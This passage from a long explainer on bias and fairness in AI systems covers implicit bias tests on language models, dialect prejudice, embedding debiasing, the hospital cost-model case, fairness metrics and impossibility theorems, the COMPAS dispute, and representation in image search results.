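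The researchers then adapted the IAT into a written task. They gave the model a list of words in random order and told it to write one of two names or group labels after each, such as "Julia" or "Ben" after words like "wedding" and "office". The score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's that do, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 paired seven school subjects with "girl", five of them humanities, and seven with "boy", five of them sciences. That gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

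Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, Bai and colleagues found statistically significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to show more bias. When asked to sort pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". But the bias did not always go against the disadvantaged group. On sexual orientation, the models leaned in favour of gay people.

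The perfect split in GPT-4's reply probably exaggerates its racial bias. A language model writes its pairings one after another, so an early choice may set a pattern for the rest. "Black" also has negative senses unrelated to race, as in "black market". Bai and colleagues still found bias, though weaker, when they used African names instead of colour words.

A second test measured bias in decisions. For example, a model would write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend which should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. Across all the models, bias was weaker in decisions than in word associations, but it was again significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The models refused to answer about 20% of the time.

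The word task also predicted these decisions better than a method based on embeddings. However, Bai and colleagues had designed the decisions around the same stereotypes and made them subtle enough to avoid refusals. Their results show that someone can elicit biased choices from a model that passes standard tests, but not how often such choices arise in ordinary use. Paired audits of hiring come closer to measuring that frequency.

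In other experiments, researchers prompt a model to reconsider its answer. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT produced stereotyped word pairs, a follow-up question was enough to get it to point out the bias in its answer. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses a similar sequence to measure bias, giving a model an IAT-style task and then asking it to reflect on its response. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites that study as evidence that explicit and implicit bias often differ in the same model.

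Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which gives them this chance without a second prompt. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that such reasoning lowers implicit bias in some cases but not others. Scores from 2024 models may therefore overstate the problem in current ones, though they would still apply where a company turns reasoning off to save time or money.

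### Judging speakers by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models without mentioning race. They compared African American English with standardised American English, using 2,019 tweets and a translation of each. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". Tests with unmatched tweets, which are less controlled but closer to real use, gave similar results.

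They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives among their strongest associations. When given the dialect, they produced only negative ones. Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models for decisions in imaginary trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence:

| Decision | African American English | Standardised American English |
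|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain the job matches.

This is better evidence that associations affect outputs than a correlation between two tests would be, because only the dialect differed within each matched pair. But no court would convict someone based on one unrelated tweet, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real case.

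Hofmann and colleagues also describe the models' hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. Their data on people come from studies between 1933 and 2012 in which Americans chose adjectives for a group the researchers named. They are therefore comparing people's open statements with models' indirect responses. It would be fairer to ask people to judge the writers of the same tweets.

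To see what post-training does, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. The favourability of the adjectives each model used when asked openly about African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 to 2. For the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues warn that feedback training goes with stronger hidden prejudice, but the increase in strength they measured could also be due to chance. Their evidence better fits a simpler explanation, that the training examples corrected statements about African Americans but didn't cover dialect, so only the statements improved.

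### What removal leaves behind

The same problem had already appeared in word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by its position along a "gender direction", which they found by subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he". Their method removes the component along this direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition. Afterwards "nurse" is equally close to "she" and "he", so the bias is gone by this measure.

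Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that words' original gender leaning was easy to recover after debiasing. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort the debiased versions into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original leaning of 88.9% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier was even more accurate, at 96.5%, on words debiased by a second method, which tried to confine gender to a single number during training so that users could discard it.

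This happens because debiasing changes a word's relationship to "he" and "she" but leaves most of its other relationships unchanged. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé screen could learn to mark down that cluster without using any word that refers to women, much as it could if the gender column were deleted from hiring data but the proxies for gender were left in place.

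The experiment overstates the problem a little. The words most strongly associated with women included "breastfeeding" and "mums", whose connection to women isn't a stereotype. Even if gender can be recovered from the embeddings, a particular system may not use it. Still, a developer who checked only the gender direction would have declared these embeddings unbiased, even though they retained nearly all the gender information.

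Caliskan and colleagues suggested letting a system learn from language as it is and setting explicit rules for how it may act on what it has learned, rather than erasing associations. People can do something similar when they know a stereotype and choose not to apply it.

### Unfair results without a prejudiced judgement

Even removing all human prejudice from the data would not guarantee fair results. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's health care costs for the following year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

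The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so cost was a poor stand-in for need. The researchers estimated that closing the gap in health at the cut-off would have raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

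Some of the difference in spending may come from prejudice, since doctors may treat Black patients differently. The difference also reflects poverty, difficulty getting to appointments and distrust of the medical system. The developers' mistake was choosing cost as the label. Searching the records for biased judgements would not have solved the problem, because the costs were accurate.

The researchers addressed the bias by changing the label. When they trained models on the same information, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the model's manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. In data on about 3.7 million patients, this version achieved an 84% reduction in the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with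 white patients who had the same scores.

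## Group fairness metrics and why they conflict

A group fairness metric tests whether a statistic of a model's decisions or errors is equal across groups. A model that passes one such test can easily fail another. The hospital model predicted costs equally accurately for Black and white patients, but Black and white patients with the same score were not equally sick.

### Five metrics and one example

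Suppose a model screens 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B have the outcome it predicts. In each group, the model finds 80% of the true cases, and 80% of its positive predictions are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
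| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictions that are wrong | 20% | 5% |

In the formulas below, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. G is the group, and the vertical bar means "given".

**Demographic parity** requires the model to select each group at the same rate:

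P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The example model fails because it selects 50% of A and 20% of B. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to this metric. First, a company could pass by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. Second, a model that never made a mistake would fail whenever base rates differ. In the example, it would select 500 people from A and 200 from B, which leaves the same 30-point gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the metric well suited to hiring and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

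**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares people who have the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula compares true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. A perfect model always passes. The example model fails because, among people without the outcome, those in A are four times as likely as those in B to get a positive prediction.

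**Equal opportunity** uses only the y = 1 half of that formula. It suits cases where a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a loan. People who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in each group, while decisions about people who would default don't affect the metric. The example model satisfies this metric because its true positive rate is 80% in both groups.

**Predictive parity** requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group:

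P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or PPV. The example model passes here too, again at 80%.

**Calibration** applies to scores. People with the same score S must have the outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version adds that the rate must equal the score, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.

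Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity once someone sets a cut-off. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are accurate for both groups. If 80 of the 100 people selected from A score 0.9, then 84 of those 100 predictions should be right. If only 20 of the 100 people selected from B score 0.9, then 66 should be right. Conversely, the example model passes predictive parity but its answers are not calibrated, because people who get a "no" have a 20% chance of the outcome in A and a 5% chance in B.

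### Chouldechova's identity

The false positive rates in the example could not have been equal, given the other figures. To see why, take a group of N people with base rate p, false positive rate FPR and false negative rate FNR (the share of true cases the model misses).

1. The group has pN true cases, and the model finds a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives.
2. A share PPV of the positive predictions is right and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. That makes pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
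3. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome.

The result is the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, so the product of the last two terms is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both. The first term is the odds of having the outcome, which are 1 in A and 0.25 in B. The false positive rates must therefore be 20% in A and 5% in B. No change to the model can make these rates equal while PPV and FNR stay at these values.

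A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to accept a worse result on another metric. Wrongly flagging another 120 people in B would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but then only half of B's positive predictions would be correct. Cutting A's false positives from 100 to 25 would lower its rate to 5%. But to keep 80% of A's positive predictions correct, the model could then correctly flag only 100 people in A, so it would find 20% of A's true cases instead of 80%.

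The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, if the model is perfect, or if the model makes no false positives but still misses some true cases. If the example model had selected 400 people in A and 160 in B, all of whom had the outcome, its PPV would be 100% and its false positive rate zero in both groups. It would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity while missing 20% of the true cases in each group.

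### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in the strict version: among people in each group with a score of v, a share v has the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
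- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from yes-or-no predictions to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

A short argument shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average over a whole group equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to:

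y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 20%, y would have to equal both 1 − x and (1 − x)/4. That is possible only if x is 1 and y is 0, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else must score 0.

The theorem covers any way of producing scores, so a panel of human experts faces the same limits as a model. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score always meets the conditions, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision.

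### Which metrics can hold together

People often state these results too strongly. *Fair Representation* (2021), for example, describes the theorem as ruling out any two fairness notions "under mild conditions". The example model is a counterexample because it satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity, even though the base rates are 50% and 20% and it makes many mistakes.

The strong claim does hold for three demanding criteria: demographic parity at every possible cut-off, equalized odds at every possible cut-off, and calibration. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, no score that is informative but imperfect can satisfy any two of them. Each pair fails for its own reason:

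- **Demographic parity and equalized odds.** If the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (true positive rate − false positive rate). With rates of 80% and 20%, a model would select 50% of A and 32% of B, a gap of 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. The gap closes only if the model selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so that its predictions carry no information.
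- **Demographic parity and calibration.** A strictly calibrated score averages out to each group's base rate, so the two groups' scores can't have the same distribution.
- **Equalized odds and calibration.** This is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues found.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that calibration is compatible with equalising one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate, but not two. Even that has a serious drawback, because any algorithm that achieves it does no better than randomising a percentage of an existing classifier's predictions.

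Developers can also apply different metrics at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) credits Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with showing in 2021 when a calibrated score can lead to yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates what this can require, using a calibrated score and groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Lowering the other group's cut-off to 0.30 brought its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's, and its false negative rate to 26.6%.

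The score is still calibrated, but people with the same score now get different decisions depending on their group. Predictive parity also fails. If false positive and false negative rates are equal across the groups, Chouldechova's identity implies that about 73% of positive predictions are correct in the group with the higher base rate and about 54% in the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these metrics began in May 2016, a few months before Kleinberg and colleagues released their proof. It concerned COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the program scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

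ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that both attract more interest from supervision agencies. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, which lead to these figures:

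| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk labels that proved right (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who did to get a low-risk label. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same record of later reoffending. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

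In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its main defence was predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk label proved right about equally often for Black and white defendants. Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates and of inflating the false positive rates by counting medium scores as higher risk.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the reporters' 45% figure already took reoffending into account. It also says that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk.

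Another of ProPublica's replies was mistaken. It divided each group's true positive rate by its false positive rate, which gave 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a higher score should change a defendant's estimated odds of reoffending, and the final odds also depend on the starting odds. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives 1.06 × 1.61, or about 1.7 to 1, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 2.23, or about 1.4 to 1, for white defendants.

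Both sides were right about their own metric. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and satisfied predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates differed by race across the whole range of cut-offs. With those base rates, it couldn't have had both predictive parity and equal error rates. Even if PPV and the false negative rate had been equal, the identity implies that the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, largely because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

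The consequences depend on how courts use the label. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants a minimum penalty and high-risk defendants a maximum one. Under this rule, the average gap in penalty between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties were one year and two years, the false positive rates ProPublica reported would make the average sentence in this group about two and a half months longer for Black defendants than for white defendants.

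ProPublica overstated the overall rate of reoffending because it kept some people who reoffended but whom it had followed for less than two years, while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction lowers PPV, which depends on the share of people who reoffend. It barely affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who don't reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only among those who do, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

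COMPAS did worse on the kind of test Northpointe preferred when ProPublica compared men and women. Among defendants rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Anyone who claims that a score is calibrated therefore needs to say for which groups.

None of these comparisons can test whether the label is accurate, because the data record arrests rather than offences. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

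### When approximate fairness is possible

Exact equality is stricter than what most developers ask for. Under Microsoft's 2022 standard, for instance, teams had to set a maximum acceptable gap. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point, across many pairs of base rates. Exact equality allowed 3,640 combinations, while a tolerance of ten points allowed 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, there were many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

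They then looked for solutions in real data. For each dataset, they asked what share of people a model could select while keeping all three metrics close enough across groups, assuming that 30% of its selections were wrong. These are some of the results:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people a model could select |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, by race | 42% to 50% | Any |
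| Ukrainian maths exam, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian-language exam, girls and boys | 4% and 11% | None |

Small gaps and base rates near 50% made success more likely. But the search used everyone's true outcome, which isn't available when a real model makes predictions. A model may therefore not be able to identify a suitable set of people from the available data, even though the search shows that one exists.

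A tolerance set in percentage points is also easier to meet when a model selects few people. If the model in the two-group example found only 20% of true cases, with 80% of its positive predictions still right, the false positive rates would be 5% in A and 1.25% in B. These rates are within five points of each other, but people without the outcome would still be four times as likely to get a positive prediction in A as in B.

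Methods for approximate fairness already exist. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted models' outputs to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as closely as possible at the same time, and reported little loss of performance. Two of the three researchers worked at LinkedIn.

The theorems still set limits on this. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only when the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a number on the unfairness that remains. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they show that:

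total unfairness = mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)]

The total on the left adds up the gaps in calibration and in balance, with more weight on gaps that affect many people and on places where the groups overlap. In the two-group example, A makes up 71% of people with the outcome and 38% of people without it, a difference of 0.33. If each prediction is replaced with the share of people given it who have the outcome, the mean squared error is 0.118. The total is then 0.118 × 0.33, or 0.039. About 0.023 of it comes from the difference between the groups in how often people given a "no" have the outcome, and 0.016 from the gap in false positive rates.

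A developer can move unfairness between these two places, but can reduce the total only by making the predictions more accurate. When Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data, reducing one gap tended to widen another and increase the total. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the formula, so a model can have a small total and still be unfair.

Demographic parity and equalized odds have a different limit. Smola and Smola show that the difference between a model's true and false positive rates can be no larger than this:

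(gap in selection rates + largest gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

Suppose a developer allows the groups to differ by up to five points in selection rate and in each error rate. If their base rates are 30 points apart, the model's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 33 points in either group. In the example model, the difference is 60 points in A and 75 in B, so meeting even these approximate standards would make the model much less useful. With base rates 12 points apart, as in the COMPAS data, the limit is 83 points, which would not constrain COMPAS because its difference is under 30. Better prediction therefore worsens the conflict between equal error rates and equal selection rates, although it eases the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

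The theorems also assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin construct an exception for outcomes measured on a scale. For example, exam marks might be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a model's only input might be whether each student is in the top or bottom half, so it predicts 75 or 25. One group makes up 90% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half, but within each half both groups have the same spread of marks. Students with the same prediction then have the same average mark in both groups, and students with the same mark get the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness hold, even though the groups' averages differ and the predictions are imperfect.

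### Fairness to individuals

Passing more metrics doesn't show that a model is fair. Smola and Smola prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of group metrics and still fail another. Group metrics also compare averages, so a model can pass them while treating two similar people very differently.

**Individual fairness** addresses that directly by requiring similar treatment for similar people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) defines it with a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y, running from 0 to 1, that measures how different they are for the task at hand. If M(x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to x's possible results, the rule is:

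distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

If two job applicants are 0.1 apart on the chosen measure of difference, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. The rule leads to demographic parity if the two groups are similar enough by that measure, but otherwise it permits a gap between their interview rates. The hard part is choosing the measure, which involves deciding, for example, whether a degree from a famous university makes two applicants different. Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be difficult to find.

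**Counterfactual fairness** requires the decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, express it like this:

P(Ŷ[G←a] = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ[G←b] = y | X = x, G = a)

X is what the developer knows about the person, and G←b means setting the person's group to b and updating whatever the group affects. Checking the condition requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each characteristic affects the others. The developer estimates hidden background factors from the person's data, changes the group, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

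*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses the example of a man with a 60% chance of getting a loan. If prejudice limits women's job opportunities, he would probably have had a different income as a woman, so working out his chance as a woman means changing his income as well as his sex. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT was simpler and changed only the user's name.

Kusner and colleagues use a hypothetical car insurer to show why ignoring race can be unfair. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars overcharges that group. If a simple linear model includes race as well as colour, it can separate the group's preference for red cars from the link between red cars and aggressive driving, and the unfairness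 disappears.

The surest way to make a model counterfactually fair is to use only information that group membership doesn't affect. If that information also has no common cause with membership, the model's predictions will have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) takes its title from this close relationship.

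Kusner and colleagues argue that their approach makes the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity irrelevant, because it replaces the recorded outcome with a target that doesn't depend on the group. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses a similar idea, correcting the data to resemble a world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. The metrics agree in that world because its base rates are equal. But its outcomes are estimates of what would have happened to people, and their accuracy depends on the causal assumptions behind them. The base rates still differ in the outcomes people actually experience, so the metrics conflict there.

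## Representational goals in search results and generated images

A representational goal is an aim about which people a system shows or describes, and how. For example, an image search for "CEO" can return pictures of nearly all men, and developers who want to change those results have a representational goal. Group fairness metrics suit systems that make decisions about people, which an image search does not do.

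### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished allocative harms, such as denied opportunities, from representational harms, such as stereotyped depictions, according to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019). *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) applies the distinction to image generators and stresses that unfair depictions encourage stereotypes, with long-term effects on society.

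Crawford also explained the distinction in a keynote at a large machine learning conference that year, which Gizmodo (2017) reported. According to *Bias I*, Crawford described allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise. A bank that refuses a loan harms one applicant on one date, and an auditor can count the refusals. A page of search results showing male CEOs has no single identifiable victim, and any harm it does comes from slightly reinforcing what many people already assume. The person who loses out may be a woman who has never used the search engine but whose employer has.

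Researchers have since divided representational harm into types that someone could test for. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) uses five types, and *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) suggests tests for four of them in software that tags photos:

| Type | What the system does | A sign of it in photo tags |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Puts people in identity categories without their consent | – |
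| Reifying groups | Presents a link between looks and a social group as natural | The gender tag changes when a tester alters someone's appearance |
| Stereotyping | Repeats oversimplified beliefs that support a harmful hierarchy | Politicians of different genders get different tags for similar headshots |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise people or things associated with a group | The tag "person" is missing after a tester adds an assistive device to the photo |
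| Demeaning | Casts a group as lower in status | A cheongsam, a Chinese dress, gets the tag "costume" |

Other lists differ. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) adds the alienation of social groups. *I don't see myself represented here at all* adopts a list that includes dehumanisation and unequal quality of service. Microsoft's 2022 standard treated quality of service as a separate goal.

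More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what the lists should classify. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) points out that some classify system behaviours, such as producing a demeaning sentence, while a 2024 taxonomy by Chien and Danks classifies effects on the world. Researchers can count behaviours by looking at outputs, but they have to study people to find the effects. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* treats all five of its types of harm as theoretical constructs that can only be measured indirectly. Counting the women on a page of CEO images is one indirect measurement, and a low count could indicate stereotyping, erasure or neither.

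### Why group metrics don't carry over

Equalized odds can't be applied to pictures of "a CEO" because it compares people who have the same true outcome, and a picture has no true outcome. A picture of a woman in an office is as correct as one of a man, so neither can be a false positive. Predictive parity and calibration can't be applied for the same reason.

Demographic parity requires a pool of candidates but not a true outcome. For a search engine, the pool is the pictures it has indexed. Suppose it has 900 usable pictures of male CEOs and 100 of female CEOs, and it shows a tenth of each. The selection rates are equal, so the page satisfies demographic parity with 90 pictures of men and 10 of women. An image generator makes each picture from scratch, so it has no pool from which to compute selection rates.

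*Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019), an audit that used Bing's image search, considers two standards: equal numbers of men and women, and numbers in proportion to the candidates. It calls the first "demographic parity", although the page with 90 men would pass under the usual definition of that term. Someone who objects to that page is comparing it with a reference distribution, a standard from outside the search engine for what mix of groups a set of results or images should have.

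### One hundred pictures of a CEO

Suppose a search for "CEO" returns 100 pictures of one person each, and 11 of those people are women. The figure is realistic. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women were 11% of the people in Google's top 100 image results for "CEO" in July 2013. How far short the page falls depends on the reference distribution:

| Reference distribution | Women expected in 100 pictures | Shortfall |
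|---|---|---|
| US chief executives, 2012 | 27 | 16 |
| US chief executives, 2025 | 33 | 22 |
| Managing directors and chief executives worldwide | About 20 | About 9 |
| An even split | 50 | 39 |
| A user who asked for "a female CEO" | 100 | 89 |

The 2025 figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The world figure comes from the International Labour Organization, as reported in NewsClick's *ILO Report Highlights Global Occupational Gender Disparities, Senior Management Gender Gap*. That figure depends on which companies are counted. In a survey of mid-sized firms reported in People Matters' *Women hold 43% of senior HR roles* (2026), 23.8% of CEOs were women.

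Eleven women in 100 pictures of CEOs is too few by every row of the table. A system that drew its CEOs at random from a workforce that was 20% women would show 11 or fewer only about 1% of the time. If the page showed 25 women instead, that would be too few for the United States but too many for the world, so even the direction of the error would depend on the reference chosen.

A user's request overrides the other references when it settles who should be shown. The request "CEO" alone gives no guidance about sex. Many requests fall in between, such as "the directors of a Japanese carmaker in 1960," which mentions neither sex nor ethnicity but leaves little doubt about either.

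Using the national workforce as the benchmark doesn't always produce a single number. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared generated images with US employment figures for 20 occupations, including "cleaner". Official statistics divide cleaners into janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Between 8% and 20% of the cleaners in their images were women, depending on the generator, which is 9 to 21 points below the figure for janitors and 69 to 81 points below the figure for maids. "Scientist" has a similar problem, since about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists are women.

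Any proportional reference can also leave out small groups. A group that makes up 1% of a population would be absent from 37% of random sets of 100 pictures. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) argues that avoiding erasure means including such groups whatever their statistical share. Unlike a proportional standard, this sets a minimum presence and leaves the rest of the mix open.

A single user seldom sees enough pictures to judge whether a system meets a representational goal. If a generator makes four pictures and each has a 27% chance of showing a woman, all four will show men about 28% of the time. If the chance is 50%, this will still happen about 6% of the time. Auditors therefore need hundreds of images to estimate the mix.

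### What audits of image search found

The CEO figure comes from Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They downloaded Google's top 100 images for 96 occupations and paid three online workers to label the people in each picture. They then dropped occupations whose labels would be misleading, such as firefighters, who often appeared as dark silhouettes that workers tended to label as men, and hairdressers, who were usually pictured with a client. That left 45 occupations to compare with US employment figures.

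CEO was one of the worst cases. Women were 25% of the authors pictured and 56% of actual authors. They were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and half of real ones. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineer, pharmacist and nurse practitioner, women's share of the pictures was within five percentage points of their share of the actual jobs. Kay told the University of Washington that it was surprising "how good the image search results were, just in terms of numbers".

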